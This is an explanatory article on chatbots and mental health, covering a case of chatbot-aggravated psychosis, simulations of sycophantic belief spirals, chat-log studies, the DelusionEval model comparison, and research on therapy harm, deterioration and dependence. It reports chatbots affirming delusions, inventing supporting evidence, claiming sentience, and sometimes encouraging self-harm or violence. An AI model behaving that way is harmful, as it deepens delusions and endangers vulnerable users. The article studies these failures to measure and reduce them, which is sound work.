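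She stayed up another night with the chatbot, pressing it to "unlock" information about her brother and to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote that she was not crazy and that a door was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm". Hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her, agitated and sure she could talk to him. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

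Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it much harder to manipulate. Three months later, after she lost sleep because of air travel, the delusions about her brother returned, along with a belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time they arose with little encouragement from the chatbot.

### Cause, aggravation or content

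People who discuss such cases often conflate three claims: that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, that they worsen an existing or developing illness, and that they only supply the subject matter of a delusion that would have formed anyway.

The claim about subject matter has historical support, since psychiatrists in 1919 were already describing patients who believed a machine controlled them through invisible wires. In another case report, *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) also observe that delusions often reflect the themes of their society. Ms. A's second episode fits this pattern. Her first fits aggravation better because, in the logs, the chatbot adds material to her belief. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it helped the delusion form. It is impossible to know whether she would have become psychotic that week without it, given the lost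 sleep, the stimulant and what she called a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. A neuropsychiatrist who was not involved told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

Other case reports also involve possible causes besides the chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a week of total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, so doctors also checked her for physical illness.

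A Danish team, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, looked for cases more systematically. They searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, PsyPost reports. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients. The most common harm was worsened delusions, which chatbot use seemed to have caused in 11 patients. The researchers also found patients who used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, such as understanding their symptoms.

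All of these patients were already receiving psychiatric care, so the study is about whether chatbots worsen existing illness, not whether they make healthy people ill. The researchers stress that they have not shown causation. The figure of 38 out of 54,000 is also not a rate of harm, because clinicians only write about chatbots if the subject comes up, and nobody knows how many of the patients used one.

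The incidence (the number of new cases in a population over a given time) is therefore unknown. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, a support organization for people who report emotional harm from AI. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of mental-health problems, but such estimates don't identify the cause. Some users would become psychotic anyway. If, for illustration, 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in spring 2025 would have 100,000 first episodes a year even if the chatbot had no effect.

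To find out whether chatbots cause additional cases of psychosis, researchers would need to follow large groups of people and compare heavy users with others who have similar sleep, drug use and earlier symptoms. They would also need to record whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first, because people who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, so long nights with a chatbot can be an early symptom. On present evidence, chatbots probably do aggravate some delusions, but they have not been shown to cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

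### The feedback loop

The argument that chatbots play a causal role rests partly on a plausible mechanism, which *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls bidirectional belief amplification. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Suppose a woman writes that her colleagues may be watching her, and the chatbot treats this as reasonable. She takes the reply as an outside opinion, becomes surer, and writes her next message with more conviction. The model bases its next reply partly on that message, so it is likely to affirm her suspicion more strongly. People with psychosis may be especially susceptible, because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

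Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. However, the researchers had told the simulated users how paranoid to be and had given the chatbot personas that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The result shows that one copy of a language model can make another express more paranoia, but not that a chatbot would have the same effect on a person.

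Chandra and colleagues asked whether the loop needs an irrational user. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In their example, vaccines are safe, but she starts out 50% confident that they are safe and 50% that they are dangerous. In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, such as that day's headlines, and reports one, and she updates her belief.

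Each headline points toward the truth with a probability of 60% and toward the false belief with a probability of 40%. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed. Suppose the chatbot reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction. Her probability that vaccines are dangerous becomes:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Every further alarming report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and every reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more alarming than reassuring reports, she is over 99% confident of this, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

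An impartial chatbot picks one of the two headlines at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on which opinion they voiced first. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, so sycophancy adds to the harm that false statements do by themselves.

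Banning false statements reduces spirals but doesn't prevent them, because the chatbot can still choose which true headline to report. The model's settings imply the following chances that a report supports the false belief:

| Chatbot | After she voices the false belief | After she voices the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, limited to true statements | 64% | 16% |
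| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of two headlines is alarming (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A truthful sycophant therefore helps a user who leans toward the truth. But once a user is more than about 71% confident in the falsehood, its reports push her further from the truth on average, although every one of them is accurate. Three alarming headlines in a row would raise a user's confidence in the falsehood from 50% to 77%.

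Warning users also helps only in part. The researchers simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how much from its replies. Far fewer of these users spiraled, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, more still spiraled than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, they noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts was more dangerous for these users than one that invented evidence, probably because a biased selection of facts is harder to detect.

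The model proves that a spiral can occur without faulty reasoning, but real spirals may work differently. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a spiral, but that limit applies only to people who have no source of information besides the chatbot. A real user may have a sister who disagrees, or may not trust the chatbot much. The simulated user's belief is also not a delusion as the diagnostic manual defines it, because she would abandon it given enough contrary evidence.

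### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four-fifths of them with GPT-4o. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether AI is sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious machines, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

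The team, which included a psychiatrist, defined 28 features and had Gemini 3 Flash label every message for them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Markers of sycophancy appeared in over 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's text, but in over 70% according to its chart caption.

Both figures overstate sycophancy because they count summarizing what the user has said as a marker, and this is also Linehan's second level of validation. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages, which is a more informative figure. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

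The logs also contain signs of the feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, though people who feel attached to a chatbot would probably talk to it longer anyway.

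Chatbots responded unreliably in crises. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence toward others, they encouraged violence in a third of cases according to one figure in the paper and 17% according to another.

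These percentages don't describe ordinary use, since the participants volunteered because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same chatbots flattered other users just as much without such harm. The researchers also had no diagnoses for the participants. Gemini's labels were imperfect, matching the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time in a test on 560 messages. Two researchers checked all 133 messages that Gemini had flagged for violent thoughts and found such thoughts in only 82.

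### Replaying the conversations to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned the same logs into a test for other models. They selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, averaging about 19 messages each. For each user message, the model under test receives the real transcript up to that point and writes one reply. GPT-5.1 then judges whether the reply shows a particular behavior. The researchers leave that reply out of the transcript for the next message, so the tested model never affects what the user writes.

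Four of the behaviors make up a "delusional" category. GPT-4o showed them in 50.3% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behavior.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Misstates its abilities | Talks of awakening or similar themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 41.1 |
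| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 19.1 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 36.9 | 68.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 85.3 |
| Original chatbot replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.0 | 92.6 |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright, and most of its 15.6% comes from talk of awakening and consciousness, which can be harmless. But it sometimes claimed to have feelings. When a user mentioned a promise to make the chatbot feel things, GPT-5.4 replied that this "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me". The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied to the same message that it has no feelings in the human sense.

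Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which predates GPT-4o, scored 32.3% on the delusional category. For GPT-5.4, more reasoning before replying made no statistically clear difference. The researchers could read the reasoning of a large Qwen model, which often justified harmful replies as role-play or metaphor. In one case, the model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", then answered the user as a being born for a mission of love.

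A model that rarely endorses delusions can still reply badly. The small Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the replies that the judge checked for this, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4.

Failures were more common in longer conversations. When the researchers included the 350 messages before the selected stretch, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This comparison required long conversations, which may differ from short ones in other ways. Across the delusional behaviors, each additional 100 messages raised the rate by about four percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behavior. These results support the argument in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that risk builds up over days or weeks, so safety tests should follow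 whole conversations.

DelusionEval deliberately uses stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so its percentages are not rates for everyday use. This selection helps explain why the original replies, most of them by GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviors 86.2% of the time, while GPT-4o scored only 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. A model's replies vary, and replies chosen for being bad will usually look worse than a second attempt. The original conversations may also have included a system prompt or memories that the replay lacked. A fair measure of progress is therefore the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the replay, which was about 35 percentage points (95% interval 28 to 42).

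Replaying old conversations can make a newer model look worse or better than it would in real use. The model has to continue a conversation full of another chatbot's flattery, which it might never have produced. On the other hand, it writes only one reply at a time, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the user pushed back, and it leaves out the memory features of real products. The judge matched the majority of human raters on about 80% of messages in earlier checks, so small differences between models mean little. The judge is also an OpenAI model, and could conceivably give higher ratings to replies in the style of other OpenAI models.

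Earlier tests of delusion-linked behavior used invented users. Moore and colleagues mention a simulated benchmark by Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, in which many models confirmed delusions, and Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, in which every model tested reinforced them. Real transcripts contain private rituals and shared histories that a simulation might not reproduce, but transcripts from 18 people cannot represent everyone at risk. Companies have since released successors to the newest models in DelusionEval, so the table describes the models of early 2026.

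### Neither colluding nor arguing

Therapists who treat psychosis generally validate the person's fear or grief and examine the delusion with them as a hypothesis. They try not to collude with the delusion, because that gives it a second supporter. They also try not to argue against it head-on, because the person may defend it, much as Miller's drinkers resisted confrontation, and the therapist may lose the person's trust. Moore and colleagues' chat-log study cites cognitive models of psychosis in which other people's ordinary doubts and questions (reality-testing) help keep an unusual idea from becoming a delusion. A chatbot that only validates the idea removes that check.

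Suppose Ms. A had asked at 3 a.m. whether her brother was waiting for her to find him. Telling her that she was delusional would probably have ended the conversation. An assistant could have replied: "You miss him, and I understand why you'd hope he left something you could talk to. I've found no sign that he did, and there is nothing here for me to unlock. I could imitate the way he wrote, but I would be making it up. You've been awake for most of two nights, and that can make coincidences feel like messages. Could you leave this until you've slept? Is there someone who knew him that you could call in the morning?" This reply states the facts once, without debating them, and addresses her grief and lack of sleep.

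Unlike an assistant, a therapist can hear how fast a client talks, speak to relatives and arrange for medication. An assistant may not know whether the user believes what they are writing. One of the 19 users began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. Ms. A's request for "magical realism energy" could have come from a novelist. When a story starts to involve the user's own life, the assistant can step out of it and ask the user whether they think any of it is real.

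Developers also have to avoid the opposite mistake of building an assistant that treats every large claim as a symptom, which would insult religious users and people with good ideas. If someone believes they have solved a famous mathematical problem, the assistant can look for an error, explain it plainly if it finds one, and suggest showing the work to someone who knows the field. It doesn't need to assess the person's mental health. Since long conversations seem to weaken a model's judgment, it might also help to have a fresh copy of the model check the proof without seeing the earlier conversation and its praise.

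## Harm and deterioration

If a person gets worse over months of nightly conversations with an assistant, the decline may have happened because of the assistant, for unrelated reasons, or despite some help from it. Psychotherapists face the same uncertainty when a client gets worse during treatment, so researchers distinguish several kinds of bad result.

Deterioration is a worsening of symptoms larger than measurement error, whatever its cause. A treatment harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. If it leaves them no better off, it has failed to benefit them, and it can still cost them money and delay better help. A side effect is an unwanted effect of treatment, such as bad dreams during exposure therapy, and can occur even when the person benefits overall.

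Suppose four people who each score 15 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire start using a chatbot:

| Result | Score after two months | Score they would have had without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration but no harm | 23 | 23 |
| Deterioration and harm | 23 | 12 |
| Harm but no deterioration | 12 | 5 |
| Failure to benefit | 12 | 12 |

Researchers can't observe the last column, so they estimate it from similar people who did not use the chatbot. Harm without deterioration is the easiest result to miss, because the person has improved and may well be grateful.

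In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Bergin described what he called the deterioration effect. In several studies, treated and untreated clients had changed by about the same amount on average, but the treated clients' results varied more. Bergin concluded that therapy had helped some clients and made others worse, and that these effects cancelled out in the average.

Scott Lilienfeld's *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007) gives a provisional list of potentially harmful therapies, including programs that tried to frighten teenagers out of crime and techniques for recovering supposedly forgotten memories of abuse. In *Potentially harmful therapies*, Williams, Botanov and colleagues re-examined the statistics behind the list. They found evidence of harm for some treatments, but most of their measures were ambiguous.

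### Psychological debriefing after trauma

The best-known treatment on Lilienfeld's list is psychological debriefing, which aimed to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition marked by flashbacks, nightmares and constant alertness to danger. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) traces it to efforts to keep up soldiers' morale after combat. In the 1980s it spread to accident victims, rescue workers and many others. Some British police forces, and banks in Britain and Australia, made it compulsory after a traumatic incident, partly to avoid lawsuits.

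In a typical version, a helper meets people within days of the event and leads them through seven stages. After an introduction, the participants go over the facts, then their thoughts, then their emotional reactions. The helper explains that such reactions are normal, discusses plans for the future and closes the session.

Rose and colleagues reviewed 15 trials of single-session debriefing and found no evidence that it prevented PTSD or reduced depression or anxiety. In one trial with a 13-month follow-up, the odds of PTSD were about 2.5 times as high in the debriefed group (95% interval 1.24 to 5.09). The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

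The trial with the longest follow-up involved 106 people admitted to a hospital in Oxford after road accidents. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, 2000) traced 61 of them after three years. Patients who had a one-hour debriefing reported more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble in daily life than the control group. Among patients who had many intrusive memories at the start, the control group recovered but the debriefed patients still had symptoms. This is harm without deterioration, since the debriefed patients mainly missed a recovery they would otherwise have had. Mayou and colleagues suspect that going over the accident so early interfered with natural recovery or led patients to brood on it.

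The evidence that debriefing does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. The comparison of patients with many intrusive memories involved only about 17 people, and those who were debriefed had more serious injuries. Most of the 15 trials scored poorly for quality, and two of the larger ones found no difference, including one of group debriefing with 1,050 soldiers.

Recipients often liked debriefing, and Rose and colleagues note that its supporters pointed to this popularity as a sign that it met a need. In one of the reviewed trials, Rhonda Small and colleagues offered Australian mothers a talk with a midwife after a cesarean or other operative birth. More than nine in ten of those who had the talk rated it helpful or very helpful. Six months later, 17% of the debriefed group were depressed, compared with 14% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

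An assistant could easily repeat the debriefing procedure without anyone planning it. Suppose a woman writes from a hospital bed on the night of a car crash. A model trained to be a good listener might ask what happened, what went through her mind and how she felt, and she might rate the conversation highly. Nobody has tested whether this does the same harm as a debriefing, but the trials are a reason not to press her for details. She should still be free to talk about the crash if she wants to. Mayou and colleagues recommend immediate support and practical help, followed by a later check for people whose symptoms persist.

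### When a change is larger than measurement error

To count deterioration, researchers need to decide how large a rise in symptoms has to be. A score can go up because the person is worse, or because they misread a question or filled in the form on a bad day. The reliable change index compares the change with the amount of error to expect:

Standard error of one score = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Standard error of a difference = standard error of one score × √2

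Reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) / standard error of a difference

Here SD is the standard deviation of people's scores, and reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistent the questionnaire is. The √2 is there because both scores contain error. If a person hasn't really changed, the index falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so researchers usually treat anything outside that range as a reliable change.

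With a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of one score is 6 × √0.16 = 2.4, and the standard error of the difference between two scores is 2.4 × 1.41 = 3.4. The threshold for reliable deterioration is therefore 1.96 × 3.4, or about 6.7 points. A user whose depression score rises from 14 to 22 has reliably deteriorated, but a rise from 14 to 19 is too small to count.

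Among people who have not changed, measurement error alone will push about 2.5% over the index's upper threshold, so a deterioration rate of 2% or 3% may contain little real worsening. The index also misses many people who have worsened. In the example, someone whose true score has risen by five points has only about a 31% chance of crossing the threshold.

McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, re-estimated the deterioration rate in trials of therapy for depressed young people, in which 6% of treated patients had reliably deteriorated. He assumed that changes follow a bell curve and subtracted the variation due to measurement error. By this estimate, 19% of treated patients and 36% of those in control groups truly got worse.

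The 19% includes people who worsened by amounts too small to notice. McAleavey's model implies that only about 5% truly worsened by more than the threshold, so the original 6% was a reasonable estimate of large deteriorations. But he is right that many people get somewhat worse without being counted.

Some researchers define deterioration as a rise of a fixed number of points. *Improving Adherence and Clinical Outcomes in Self-Guided Internet Treatment* used five points on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. With the standard error in the example, about 7% of people whose condition hadn't changed would show a rise that large by chance. Two studies can therefore report different deterioration rates simply because they use different thresholds.

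### Deterioration with and without therapy

Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues (2018), in *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression*, looked for deterioration rates in trials that compared therapy with a control group. Only 18 trials, 6% of those eligible, reported these rates. The median rate in the therapy groups was 4%, though it exceeded 10% in some trials. Therapy reduced the risk of deterioration by 61% relative to control groups (95% interval 43% to 73%).

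Other meta-analyses agree on the direction:

| Treatment | Deteriorated in treatment | Deteriorated in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy for depressed children and adolescents | 6% | 13% |
| Self-guided internet therapy for adults | 5.8% | 9.1% |

The figures for young people come from *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, which covers 38 trials. The figures for adults come from *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, which covers 3,805 participants. The internet programs are probably the closest parallel to a therapy chatbot, because people use them without a therapist.

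A deterioration rate can't show whether a treatment does harm without a comparison group. If 6% of a chatbot's users deteriorate, that is an improvement if 13% of similar people would have deteriorated without it, but a sign of harm if only 3% would have. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of advice from GPT-4o, 6% to 8% of participants in each group deteriorated, including the group that chatted about hobbies.

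Even a comparison group shows only therapy's net effect on deterioration. In Metapsy's *Can psychotherapy have negative effects?*, a summary for patients, Pim Cuijpers reports that about 5% of people deteriorate with therapy for depression and 13% without it. He infers that clients who deteriorate in therapy would probably have done so anyway, which may be right, but the figures don't establish it. If 13 of 100 clients would have deteriorated without therapy, a 5% rate could mean that therapy prevented 8 of those cases and caused none, or that it prevented 11 and caused 3 others.

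The trials have other weaknesses. According to the National Elf Service, only 3 of the 18 trials in the 2018 analysis met all four of its quality criteria. Some control groups may also have done badly because being told to wait for treatment is discouraging.

### Asking people whether treatment harmed them

Symptom scales leave out many of the bad effects that clients describe, such as shame at being in therapy, worry about the sessions or trouble with their families. In a 2016 survey, Mike Crawford and colleagues asked more than 14,000 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales directly about bad effects, and about 5% reported lasting ones.

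Alexander Rozental and colleagues published a more detailed instrument, the Negative Effects Questionnaire, in the same year. Its 32 items cover problems such as new symptoms, poor-quality treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and a sense of failure. For each problem, people report whether it happened, how badly it affected them, and whether they think the treatment or something else caused it. Developers could adapt most of these items for assistants, for example by asking users whether they have come to feel unable to manage without the chatbot.

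Patients' reports can draw attention to harms that nobody thought to measure, but patients can't always tell how therapy affected them. They may blame it for a depression that would have happened anyway, or not notice that it slowed their recovery.

### Why a company can miss harm in its own data

A developer with data on millions of conversations may still overlook the people its assistant harms, partly because averages can hide them. Suppose an assistant lowers depression scores by 2 points for 95% of its users and raises them by 10 points for the other 5%. The average user improves by 1.4 points, which looks like a modest success. Bergin's clue, a wider spread of results, would be small. If changes in score would otherwise have a standard deviation of 6 points, the harmed group would raise it only to about 6.5. The developer would do better to report the share of users who deteriorated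 and compare it with the share in a control group.

Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. Therabot's trial gave the chatbot to 106 people. Even if none of them had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still have been almost 3%, by a common rule of thumb. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 people, researchers would need roughly 235,000 people in each group. But among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, that rise would affect 50,000 more people.

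People who stop using a product also disappear from its data. Suppose an assistant harms 100 of its 1,000 users, and 60 of the harmed users leave, along with 90 of the other 900. A survey of current users would then find 40 harmed people among 850, or 4.7%, although the true rate is 10%. Trials can lose harmed participants in the same way. Rose and colleagues found that the odds of dropping out were about twice as high with debriefing as without it. To get an accurate rate, a developer has to choose the sample at the start and follow up the people who leave.

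### Twenty-two harms and no rates

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, collected 119 articles on how chatbots might damage mental health. From the 32 that were conceptual, meaning that they discussed risks without new data, the reviewers drew up a list of 22 types of harm in five groups:

- psychiatric and psychological harm, such as reinforcing suicidal thoughts
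- harm to behavior and relationships, such as emotional dependence
- harm to thinking and learning
- faulty replies, such as false information or sycophancy
- problems of privacy and regulation.

Some items are possible causes of harm rather than harms. For example, a false statement about medication does no harm if the user ignores it.

The review counts how many articles mention each concern. Thirteen mention data security, twelve mention false information, and one mentions the possibility that people will find the number of chatbots overwhelming. These counts show what researchers are concerned about. Diel and colleagues say it remains unclear how often the harms happen and how much they affect users.

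The empirical studies do little to fill this gap. Of the 29 studies on using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 tested chatbots on invented messages or cases. Such tests can show that a chatbot might give a bad reply, but not how that reply would affect a user. Six of the seven articles on AI-associated psychosis were conceptual. The strongest evidence of harm came from several experiments in which people who had delegated mental work to a chatbot did worse on later tasks, which is not a psychiatric symptom.

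Diel and colleagues left out articles about benefits and did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review cannot show that chatbots do more harm than good. Its long list of possible harms is also weak evidence that chatbots are dangerous, since a similar search on psychotherapy would produce a long list too.

### Adverse-event reporting for assistants

One way to start measuring these harms would be to collect reports of adverse events, as drug regulators do for medicines. An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a person during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Recording events before their cause is known matters because a pattern may appear only across many cases.

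In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, researchers propose a system in which clinicians report cases, patients can agree to donate transcripts, and researchers link these to health outcomes. A clinician who described a patient whose chatbot had supported his delusions also recommends asking patients which models they use, how often and for what, and how this affects their work and relationships. A useful report would record at least:

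- what happened, when, how serious it was and how long it lasted
- the product, the model version, and whether memory was switched on
- how much the person had used it in the preceding days and weeks, and for what
- other possible causes, such as lost sleep, drugs, bereavement or earlier illness
- whether the problem eased when the person stopped, and returned if they started again
- who made the report, and whether the person agreed to share the conversation.

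The reporting system should cover slower changes, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends, as well as emergencies. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants' reliance on the assistants had often grown so gradually that they did not notice. A developer can't count on the assistant to spot such changes, because even therapists often fail to foresee which clients will deteriorate.

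Privacy is a serious objection to sharing transcripts. A transcript may contain a user's most intimate thoughts and details about a husband or sister who never agreed to share them. Vecchione and colleagues found that users expected confidentiality they don't legally have. If a company scanned every conversation for signs of harm and passed on the ones it flagged, it would find more cases, but people with suicidal thoughts might stop mentioning them. It would be safer to make reports voluntary, send them to an independent body, and ask separately for permission to include a transcript. Voluntary reports would miss many people, including some who are too ill to report anything or don't believe they are ill.

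It is harder to establish whether a chatbot caused the harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. Those beliefs may be correct, but a single case can't confirm them. Even when someone relapses after returning to a chatbot, the cause can be unclear. Ms. A, for example, had also restarted a stimulant and lost sleep. Publicity would also affect the number of reports, since people report more after reading about a lawsuit, and a company that makes reporting easy will look more dangerous than one whose form is hard to find.

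These are good reasons not to treat the number of reports as a rate of harm, but reports could still be useful as warnings. If reports of sleepless, elated users tripled in the week after a model update, the developer should investigate at once and could compare users who had received the update with those who had not. Monitoring reports in this way might have caught a change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, although OpenAI withdrew that update within days anyway.

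Reporting would reveal much less of the harm that occurs without deterioration. If an assistant talks through a breakup with someone every evening and this slows her recovery by three months, she has no sudden event to report and may be grateful for the company. Detecting that harm would require a trial that compares users with similar people who had a different assistant or none.

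## Dependence and support that is meant to end

A therapist and client both expect their meetings to end. Therapists call this ending termination, and they try to plan for it from the start. When a woman talks through her breakup with an assistant every evening, there is usually no such plan, and the assistant will be just as available next year.

### How therapists plan an ending

Therapist and client first agree on goals, so that both can recognize when the work is done. The woman might want to sleep through the night and get through a weekend without checking what her former partner has posted. As she gets closer to these goals, the therapist spaces the sessions out, from weekly to monthly, so she handles ordinary setbacks alone but can still discuss them afterwards. They rehearse what she has learned. For example, she might talk through a bad evening before the therapist comments. They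 also write a relapse plan, which lists early signs of trouble, what helped last time and whom to contact if that fails.

A therapist also has a duty not to abandon a client. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when a client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it or is being harmed by it. Before stopping, they should normally discuss this with the client and suggest other providers where appropriate.

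Endings can be hard even when they are planned. In *Mentalizing the therapist*, therapists who ran five-month groups for borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions and relationships, found ending therapy harder than in longer treatment. *Mentalizing the patient* describes patients in the same kind of therapy who had assumed beforehand that longer treatment was better. Most later judged the length right, though some still wanted more. People who feel overwhelmed may overestimate how much help they will need.

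### How much therapy is enough

In 1986 Kenneth Howard and colleagues treated a therapy session like a dose of medicine and estimated how many sessions it took for half of outpatients to improve (*Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*). About 50% had improved by session 8 and 75% by session 26, according to *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?*. That review also describes a criticism by Hansen, Lambert and Forman, who found that clients in ordinary services averaged only five sessions and just 20% improved. They argued that any limit should be well above 20 sessions if more than half of clients are to improve substantially.

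For depression, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* suggests 12 to 16 sessions for most patients, but says the relationship between the number of sessions and improvement remains unclear. *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* reports that about 96% of patients who ever responded to therapy had first responded by 12 to 24 sessions. This figure excludes patients who never responded and includes those who later relapsed.

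The frequency of therapy sessions may matter more than the total number. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* summarizes a meta-analysis in which the number of sessions barely predicted the benefit, but having two sessions a week instead of one, with the same total, raised the effect size by 0.45. A later randomized trial confirmed that frequency matters. Frequent conversations with an assistant during a bad month are therefore not a warning sign in themselves.

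Howard's curve flattens as sessions accumulate, which suggests that each session adds less than the last. Michael Barkham, William Stiles and colleagues proposed another explanation, the good-enough level, in which clients stay until they have improved enough and then leave. Suppose some clients improve by two points a session and others by one, and everyone leaves after gaining eight points. The fast group leaves after four sessions and the slow group after eight. Both gain the same amount, so a chart of improvement against sessions attended would be flat, even though each client's last session helped as much as the first.

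In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, depression scores fell by about one more point for each session attended, up to seven, and then the gains leveled off. The leveling off could reflect diminishing returns or differences between people who left early and those who stayed, since most people who dropped out did so before session eight.

If people leave when they are well enough, a fixed limit on conversations would cut off those who improve slowly. A user who stops coming back may also have improved enough to stop, although a company that counts return visits would record her as a loss.

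### Reliance and dependence

Dependence is continued use that a person finds hard to give up and that does not serve their wellbeing. By this definition, a man with diabetes who cannot give up insulin is not dependent on it, because it keeps him alive. Someone who takes every tax question to an assistant is not dependent either if they could stop without much trouble.

The woman with the breakup would be dependent if she could not face an evening without the chatbot and the conversations were no longer helping her. To judge this, it would help to know whether she could manage a week without it, whether she handles more on her own than she did a month ago, and whether she still sees her friends. The number of messages she sends would not be enough to tell.

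### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

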